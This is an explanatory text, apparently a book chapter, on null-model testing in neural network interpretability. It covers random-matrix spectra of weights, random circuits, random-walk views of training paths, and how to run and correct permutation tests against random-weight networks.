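A weight matrix can also have structure that does not divide neurons into groups. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, look for it by comparing a layer with a random matrix. Take a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, and calculate the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. Each one measures how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction. If the weights are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of σ², then in a large matrix almost all the eigenvalues lie between

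σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. An eigenvalue well above the upper edge is a sign that many weights share a pattern.

In one layer of LeNet5, a digit recogniser from the 1990s, most of the 500 eigenvalues fitted the law with an upper edge of about 3.5, and several outliers lay between about 5 and 25. Larger networks such as AlexNet had a long tail of large eigenvalues with no clear edge. Martin and Mahoney described such tails with a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues λ falls as λ^(−α). Later papers on their theory treat an α between 2 and 6 as a sign that a layer is well trained.

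Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, used the same null and found that most of the spectrum still looked random after training, with only the largest values and their directions departing from the null. In most of the networks they examined, the tail did not follow a power law, which leaves α without a clear meaning. They also point out that weights can match the null and still contain everything a network has learned. For example, a network that learns to perfectly copy another one with random weights will look random too.

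The main criticism of α is more recent and comes from Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026). In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, they trained 100 digit classifiers to about 97% accuracy. On average, every layer had an α between 2 and 6. They then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights. For some of the middle layers, this reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, yet α often moved far outside that range. Replacing a layer with new random weights instead reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but α was much the same as after the reset. One therefore could not tell from α whether a change was nearly harmless or had destroyed the classifier's accuracy. They found a similar lack of connection between α and performance in larger image and language models.

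They also trained networks while holding α between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20, and all three groups performed about equally well. However, networks whose layers started with an α between 1 and 3 failed to generalise, so very low values may matter. The measure could still correlate with quality among networks trained in the usual way, but a good α is not evidence that a particular layer is useful.

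This criticism does not affect the simpler test for outliers, but that test assumes that the weights average zero. If a 512 by 512 matrix has independent weights whose average is a tenth of a standard deviation below zero, one eigenvalue will be at about 7.3σ², well above the edge at 4σ². As the previous chapter described, training on random data can shift weights in the negative direction. An outlier could therefore appear even if the network had learned nothing about its task.

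Shuffling the weights before calculating the eigenvalues helps to identify such cases. The shuffled matrix has the same values in a random arrangement, so any outlier that remains must come from the values, for example from a nonzero average or a few huge weights. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, use these remaining outliers as a warning sign of overfitting. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training data. When they continued training far beyond that point, accuracy on new examples eventually fell again. As it fell, outliers appeared in the shuffled matrices, where they had been almost absent before. Some outliers are harmless, so the researchers need a further test to interpret them.

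### Random circuits

To show that a circuit performs a task, researchers usually disable the rest of the network and check that the circuit still works, but a random part of the network might pass the same check. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed tests for this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They treat a language model as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the layers of neurons between the heads. An edge connects two nodes when one uses the other's output, and a circuit is a subset of the edges.

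Edges outside the circuit still need some value. In one task, the prompt gives the year an event began, such as 1973, and the model has to complete the year it ended. The researchers run the model on the same prompt with the start year changed to 1901, and use the values from that run for all the edges outside the circuit. The circuit is faithful if it then scores about the same as the full model.

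The null consists of 100 random circuits, each built by adding complete paths from input to output until it has the required number of edges. The researcher tests whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits built this way. To conclude this at the 5% level, the researcher must find that the proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. Researchers had built two of them into small models by hand and discovered the other four in trained models. Of the discovered circuits, those for the year task and for identifying an indirect object were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. The other two, which continue a repeated sequence and complete the documentation of a Python function, were more faithful than random circuits 30% as large as the model.

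Shi and colleagues also applied three stricter tests without this null:

| Circuit | Performs as well as the full model | Removing it removes all information about the task | Has no unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated sequence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Python documentation | No | No | Yes |
| Indirect object | No | No | No |
| Year | No | No | No |

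About half the edges in the year circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. A circuit can therefore be far better than a random one and still include edges it hardly needs. A "yes" in the table means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the first two tests would miss one.

The researchers also compared the damage from removing each discovered circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing the discovered circuit did significantly more damage in three of four cases, the exception being the Python documentation circuit. But for the year and indirect-object tasks, removing every edge in the model did less damage than removing the proposed circuit alone when the researchers substituted values from altered prompts, though not when they substituted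 zeros. The outcome of a removal test can therefore depend on how researchers disable the edges.

Random circuits are often easy to beat. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random ones with the same number of edges. The result was closer in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studied a small model from particle physics. A proposed circuit of six attention heads scored 0.953, where 1 is perfect, while 200 random sets of six averaged 0.869. Eight of the random sets did at least as well as the proposed circuit, so about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets of six from the model's 16 heads probably would too.

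The null also doesn't account for the search that led to the circuit, because it compares a circuit researchers found by looking for components that matter with sets drawn at random. Even if no set of heads had a special role, a search through all 8,008 sets would find one near the top of the ranking, just as every genome has a most unusual 1% of windows. A stricter null would repeat the whole search after shuffling the answers, then compare the best circuits from the two searches.

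Comparing discovered circuits with random ones can also mislead if their sizes aren't matched. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often two reasonable analyses of the same model lead to different claims about which parts matter. Across all sizes, the claims differed in 73% of pairs for discovered circuits and 68% for random ones, so the discovered circuits looked less stable than the random ones. But random circuits with 1,000 edges or more touched every component of the model, so they always supported the same claim. Among circuits of equal size, the claims differed in 27% of pairs for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones.

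### Random walks and the shape of a training path

A network with a million weights traces a path through a million-dimensional space as it trains. To draw the path, researchers often use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points on the path vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first two components often contain most of the variation, and the path plotted along them is often a smooth curve. Such a plot is not enough to show that training follows a simple route.

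Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a random walk produces the same picture. When a space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, independent steps are almost perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then proportional to the number of steps between them. These distances determine the result of the analysis, so nearly all such walks look alike. Position along the kth component follows a cosine wave with k half-cycles, and for a long walk that component's share of the variance is

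6/(π²k²)

which is about 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola, even though the walk has no preferred direction. The calculation builds on work from 2017 by James Moore and Hasan Ahmed, who had applied the idea to the evolution of influenza.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. In the middle of training, its path looked almost identical to a random walk, except that the first component contained more of the variance, as it would if the walk also drifted steadily in one direction. The shape of the path therefore does little to distinguish training from a random walk. A smooth, apparently simple path is not evidence that training found a simple route, and the resemblance does not show that training is random, since the classifier reached 71% accuracy on ImageNet.

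The basic walk also assumes that all steps have the same typical size and the same kind of randomness. In real training, the steps usually shrink and the noise depends on the current weights. A random walk with exponentially shrinking steps resembled the path of a whole training run more closely than the basic walk did.

### Weight movement in a code model

The distance that weights travel can be more informative than the shape of their path. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, measured it in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that trained on about two trillion tokens with a constant step size η for nearly all of that time. With Adam and similar optimisers, a weight moves by roughly η at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. If successive steps were independent, D steps would move it by about

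η × √D

With OpenCoder's η of 0.0003, this null predicts a movement of about 0.047 over 25,000 steps. Over intervals of 20,000–30,000 steps, the real weights moved 0.65 times as far as predicted early in training and 0.30 times as far late in training. Successive steps therefore partly cancelled out, increasingly so as training went on, as if the weights were confined to a shrinking region.

The two ratios could be inaccurate because Wilam measured only one of the model's 24 layers and OpenCoder's developers did not publish the optimiser settings. The decline between the ratios is more reliable because η stayed the same, although a decline in the actual step size would also contribute to it.

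Wilam also studied which neurons respond to 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for". For each element, it took the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly and followed this set through training. For 16 elements, the grammar determines what comes next at certain positions, so Wilam could also measure the loss there. The loss stopped falling within the first 4% of training, but the sets of neurons kept changing until the end.

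To check whether the current neurons mattered, Wilam removed them and compared the increase in loss with the increase from removing random sets of the same size, using 320 sets for each element.

| Tokens seen | Extra loss from removing the current neurons |
|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.06 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 |
| 2 trillion | 0.40 |

An extra loss of 0.40 means the typical probability the model gives to the correct token is about a third lower than after removing a random set. The model came to depend more on these neurons while its performance at these positions stayed flat. The neurons identified at 84 billion tokens no longer had a clear effect at the end of training. Removing them raised the loss by only 0.14 more than removing a random set, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.42. That result alone would be weak evidence that they had lost their role, but in a direct comparison, removing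 them also raised the loss significantly less than removing the current set did.

However, the chosen neurons respond strongly at the tested positions, while many neurons in a random set of the same size may hardly respond there. Removing the random set therefore changes less. A null that also matched the neurons' activity would show how much of the difference activity explains.

### Testing whether a change would have been visible

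Wilam expected most sets of neurons to stop changing at some point, but found no such point for any of the 169 elements. To check the method's power, Wilam altered the measured records so that the change stopped at a known date, either abruptly or gradually, and ran the same detection rule on them.

The rule detected more than 99% of abrupt stops at all five dates tested, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It also detected more than 99% of gradual stops at dates up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or later. In 338 records without an added stop, it gave no false alarms.

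The check applies to a rule that Wilam corrected after seeing the data. Under one version of the original rule, 12 sets appeared to stop changing at the same point near the end of training. This was because it compared each saved model with a later one, and near the end the only later models had been saved soon afterwards. Sets change less over shorter intervals. The corrected rule excludes abrupt stops across most of the training run, but it could have missed a gradual one in the second half.

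## Running a null-model test on a trained network

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark argued that language models contain a model of the world, partly on the evidence that a linear probe can estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* re-tests this claim by comparing Pythia-160m, a language model with 160 million parameters, to 100 null networks. The re-test illustrates most steps of the procedure. The order of the steps matters because a researcher who has already seen the results can easily choose a null that favours them.

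### State the claim and choose the null

The claim "Pythia represents geography" could mean that training put geographical information into the network, that the later layers add to the information in the token embeddings, or that the model uses this information to predict text. The re-test examines what the later layers add. Each null network keeps Pythia's trained embeddings but has random weights in all the later layers, so any difference from Pythia must come from those layers.

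A different null would test a different claim. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), an earlier study of geography in language models, randomly permuted the probe's targets instead. The researchers retrained the probe on permuted targets 10 times and calculated

error reduction = 1 − (error on real targets)/(average error on permuted targets)

A probe with an average error of 1,000 km on real coordinates and 4,000 km on permuted ones would score 0.75. A high score shows that the probe can extract geographic information from the activations. But a probe using the embeddings alone might also score high, so the score is not evidence about the later layers.

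Some nulls don't remove the structure that a claim depends on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the activations at random. This mixes the neurons together, so it suits claims about individual neurons. It would not suit the geography claim, because the re-test used ridge regression, a linear probe that penalises large coefficients and makes the same predictions from rotated activations.

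### Match everything else

A null network should differ from the trained one only in the property that the researcher claims explains the result. If the null network has random weights, the main risk is that its activations will also differ in scale. The researcher can largely prevent this by drawing the entries of each weight matrix with the same mean and variance as those of the corresponding trained matrix, and can check that it worked by comparing the lengths of the two networks' activation vectors at each layer.

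Trained and untrained networks can also differ in their input statistics. Many image networks normalise their activations with averages stored during training, and an untrained network has only default values. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) compared networks with human brain activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Leutenegger recalculated the averages of one untrained network from 50 batches of images without changing its weights.

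If the null network needs training, its training settings must suit it. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) studied models pretrained on EEG, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity taken through the scalp. They trained each pretrained model further on a new task, alongside a copy that started from random weights. They gave the copy a learning rate ten times higher, because a rate low enough for the pretrained model would have undertrained the copy and exaggerated the benefit of pretraining.

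### Fix the statistic and repeat the whole analysis

Leutenegger's results show why researchers should choose the statistic in advance. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) reported that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one. In a follow-up, Leutenegger ran 28 analyses of the same brain data. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5, the trained one in 9, and neither in the other 14.

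The untrained network led largely because the analysis left in a pattern of brain response common to all the images. In a second dataset, it led by 0.116 in one analysis that kept this pattern, but trailed by 0.009 once Leutenegger removed differences in the overall strength of the response to each image. In a regression analysis planned beforehand, the trained network led at every setting in both datasets.

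The researcher then has to repeat the whole analysis on every null network, including retraining the probe, tuning it and choosing the layer. Jeon and colleagues found that choosing the best layer on the test data, rather than on separate validation data, raised the test score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. If a researcher picks the best layer of the trained network but reuses that layer in every null network, the trained network has an unfair advantage.

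### Calculate the P value and the effect size

With B null networks, the P value is

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one)/(B + 1)

The added ones count the observed result among the draws, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out. If the null is true, the trained network's result is one more draw from the same distribution. Each of the B + 1 results, including the observed one, then has probability 1/(B + 1) of being the largest.

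Without the 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator, a result larger than all the null draws would have a P value of zero, even though chance can produce such a result. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that with 20 draws and a 5% threshold, the uncorrected formula rejects a true null 9.5% of the time. They also calculate that with 1,000 draws for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would have a P value of zero even if none had a real effect, and no correction for multiple tests would remove them.

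For the geography probe, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of each place name and trained the probe to predict latitude and longitude. They measured R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe explains, on places it had not seen in training. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. After passing through the random layers, this fell to about 0.38. The trained final layer beat the null networks by a Z of about 25, where

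Z = (observed R² − average null R²)/(standard deviation of null R²)

No number in a set of 100 can be more than about 10 standard deviations from the set's average, so the trained network must have beaten all 100. Its P value is therefore 1/101, or 0.0099, and a larger Z could not have lowered it.

A study should report the difference in R² as well as Z, because Z depends on how much the null networks vary as well as on the size of the effect. A Z of 25 would mean an advantage of 0.05 in R² if the null networks' standard deviation were 0.002, but 0.10 if it were 0.004.

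*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. The Z of 25 does not establish this by itself, because it compares the trained final layer with the random layers' R² of 0.38, not the embeddings' 0.45. Layers that passed the embeddings on unchanged would keep the R² at 0.45 and could easily beat the random ones. The conclusion also requires the trained final layer's R² to exceed 0.45.

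The null networks also kept the trained embeddings, so the test doesn't measure the geography that training put in the embeddings, which could be most of the model's geography. Measuring it would require randomizing the embeddings too. Even random embeddings might give an R² above zero, because place names share tokens such as "San" or "burg" and a probe could learn where names with each token are common. The trained embeddings' Z of about 100 is relative to random guessing, so it doesn't show how much of their geography came from training.

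### Correct for the number of tests

Pythia-160m has 13 sets of activations to test, from the embeddings and the 12 layers after them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0038. With 100 null networks the P value can't go below 0.0099, so no layer could pass, however large its advantage. Passing requires

1/(B + 1) ≤ 0.05/13

so B must be at least 259. Strictly, the embeddings are identical in the trained and null networks, which leaves only 12 layers to test and a minimum of 239.

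The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the rejections by comparing the kth smallest P value with k × 0.05/13. Three layers with a P value of 0.0099 would be enough for a rejection, because 3 × 0.05/13 is 0.0115. Jeon and colleagues applied this method to 30 comparisons between pretrained models and randomly initialised copies. The 95% interval excluded zero in nine of them, and five of those remained significant after the correction.

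A researcher could also test all the layers at once by expressing each network's score at each layer as the number of standard deviations from that layer's average across all 101 networks, then taking each network's highest value across the 12 layers. Comparing these highest values gives a single P value, so 100 null networks are enough.

Additional draws take little compute if the null only uses random weights. Shuffled-label training requires a new training run for every draw, which is rarely practical for a large model.

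### Plant a known effect

If the test does not reject the null, the researcher needs to know whether it could have detected a real effect. For the geography probe, the researcher could add a weak signal to a null network's activations, made of one random direction multiplied by latitude and another multiplied by longitude. The signal should raise R² by the smallest amount that would matter, say 0.02. The researcher then tests the altered network against the other null networks, and repeats the procedure for each null network. If the test rejects the null for 85 of 100 altered networks, its power for an effect of that size is about 85%. This estimate applies only to information that a linear probe can read.

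Wilam's artificial stops in the training records of a code model, described in the previous chapter, served the same purpose. Leutenegger planned to find the smallest detectable difference by simulating the test, using the variation between seeds in a pilot study. Because of a programming error, the simulation first used the variation from the main analysis, but the conclusion was the same with either value. The test compared five pairs of networks and calculated how often randomly flipping the signs of the five differences would give an average at least as large. There are 32 combinations of signs, so the lowest possible P value is 1/32, or 0.031, and the next is 0.063. The test could therefore reject the null at the 5% level only if all five differences had the predicted sign.

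When planting an effect is difficult, researchers can instead test a method on a real effect that is easy to detect. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, tested five explanation methods on models that predict where proteins bind to DNA. They included two proteins, CTCF and MAX, whose binding patterns are so distinctive that any valid method should find them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the typical overlap in one model between the highlighted DNA and the known binding site was above 0.5 for CTCF but only 0.2 to 0.4 for MAX. If a method misses an easy pattern, its failure to find a harder one is weak evidence that the model does not use the harder pattern.

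### Report what stayed the same

A report of the test should describe how the null networks were made, how many there were, and what they shared with the trained one. In the geography re-test, the architecture, the trained embeddings and the place names stayed the same, and there was only one trained model. The P value therefore doesn't cover the uncertainty from the choice of places, which the researcher could estimate by resampling them. It also doesn't measure whether another training run would give the same result, which would require several networks trained with different seeds.

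### Common errors

| Error | Usual effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Comparing only with guessing | Overstates the effect of training |
| Using a single null network | Can go either way |
| Handicapping the null, for example with weights of the wrong scale | Overstates the effect |
| Removing more than the claim credits | Overstates the effect |
| Keeping part of what the claim credits | Understates the effect |
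| Choosing the best layer only for the trained network | Overstates the effect |
| Treating a failure to reject as proof of no effect | Understates the effect |

A single null network is unreliable because scores can differ a lot between random draws. In Jeon and colleagues' study, two random copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average, on scales where a perfect score is 1. In the most extreme case, one copy scored 0.857 at detecting Alzheimer's disease and another 0.741, so a pretrained model with a score of 0.80 would have scored below the first and above the second. A single training run can also mislead. One pretrained model scored 0.060 lower than its random copy with one seed, but 0.059 higher on average over five.

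The geography probe shows the effect of removing too much from the null networks. If the researchers had also randomised the embeddings, the null networks would probably have scored much lower, and the researchers would have credited the later layers with geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

The tested method can also do badly for reasons unrelated to the claim. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that an explanation method can fail a weight-randomisation check even though its output depends on the weights.

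To claim that training had no meaningful effect, a researcher needs an equivalence test. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) applied one to models that analyse brain scans. It used probes to identify where each scan was made, which is unwanted information in a medical model. An untrained model scored 0.956, compared with 0.948 and 0.926 for two pretrained ones. The equivalence test checks two hypotheses: that the untrained model is better by at least 0.05, and that it is worse by at least 0.05. Rejecting both supports the conclusion that the models differ by less than 0.05.

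The reported P value, below 10⁻⁵⁰, exaggerates the certainty because the calculation treats 200 overlapping splits of the same scans as independent. The average differences were also small, at 0.007 and 0.018. The conclusion covers only these two pretrained models and does not rule out that pretraining could add such information in others.

### How widely researchers use these tests

Such tests appear to have been rare. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed 361 papers on explainable AI from 2014 to 2020. Only five used random weights to check whether an explanation depended on the model, and three of these also used shuffled labels. About 18 papers tested explanations on artificial data for which the correct explanation was known. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new method, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence for it. These figures probably understate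 current use, because Adebayo and colleagues published their randomisation checks only in 2018.

More recent surveys measure related practices, not the use of null networks. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers published between 2010 and 2025, and its output matched a manual check of 100 papers 98% of the time. In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one interpretation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to judge the result, and 2.81% tested it in laboratory experiments.

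In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined 10 papers that explain how neural networks work internally. In their judgment, none included a test that could have falsified its claim, though three had a partial check. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field.

Practice varies between fields. Jeon and colleagues say that most reports on EEG foundation models don't include a randomly initialised copy of the model. Studies that compare networks with brains have more reason to include one, since untrained networks often match brain activity to some extent. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) ran untrained versions of all 79 architectures in its sample. The correlation between predicted and actual activity in a macaque visual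 area averaged 0.355 for trained models and 0.162 for untrained ones.

*Reason to Play* (2026) compared language models with the brains of people playing video games, and included random copies of the models because an earlier study of the same data had none. The trained models scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as the random ones. For probes, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes several baselines, including guessing the most common answer, random features and control tasks.

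Calls for null networks seem to come mostly from individual papers rather than binding rules. Leutenegger's earlier paper says that brain comparisons must always include an untrained network with the same architecture. An item in a conference checklist that appears in *ARA* (2026) asks for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for the main results, but it does not mention null networks, so a paper could meet it by showing that a probe does significantly better than guessing. Some of the methods are also still missing. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, suggests that statisticians could develop multiple-testing methods for circuits, since researchers may screen thousands of neurons.

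### Exploratory and practical work

Formal tests are less useful when a researcher is still looking for ideas. Running 259 null networks for every hunch would slow the search, and a strict threshold could discard a weak but real effect. A false lead does little harm if someone tests it later. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also regard intuition as a good starting point if it leads to a hypothesis with clear null and alternative outcomes.

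The exemption is easy to abuse, because readers may take a few striking examples as an established result. Leavitt and Morcos warn that an attractive picture can create a feeling of understanding whether or not the picture is accurate. Looking at the same kind of examples from a handful of random networks takes little time and can eliminate many false leads. Any later formal test should use new inputs, because the original ones already fit the hypothesis they suggested.

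If a probe reliably detects personal data in new text, an engineer may not care whether training produced the information it uses. The relevant comparison is then with a simpler tool. When Jeon and colleagues trained only a probe on each model, none of the models recognised emotions better than a baseline that used only the strength of the EEG signal in five frequency bands. In Leutenegger's regression analysis, a baseline that used only the brightness and contrast of each image predicted V1 activity better than any of the networks, trained or untrained.
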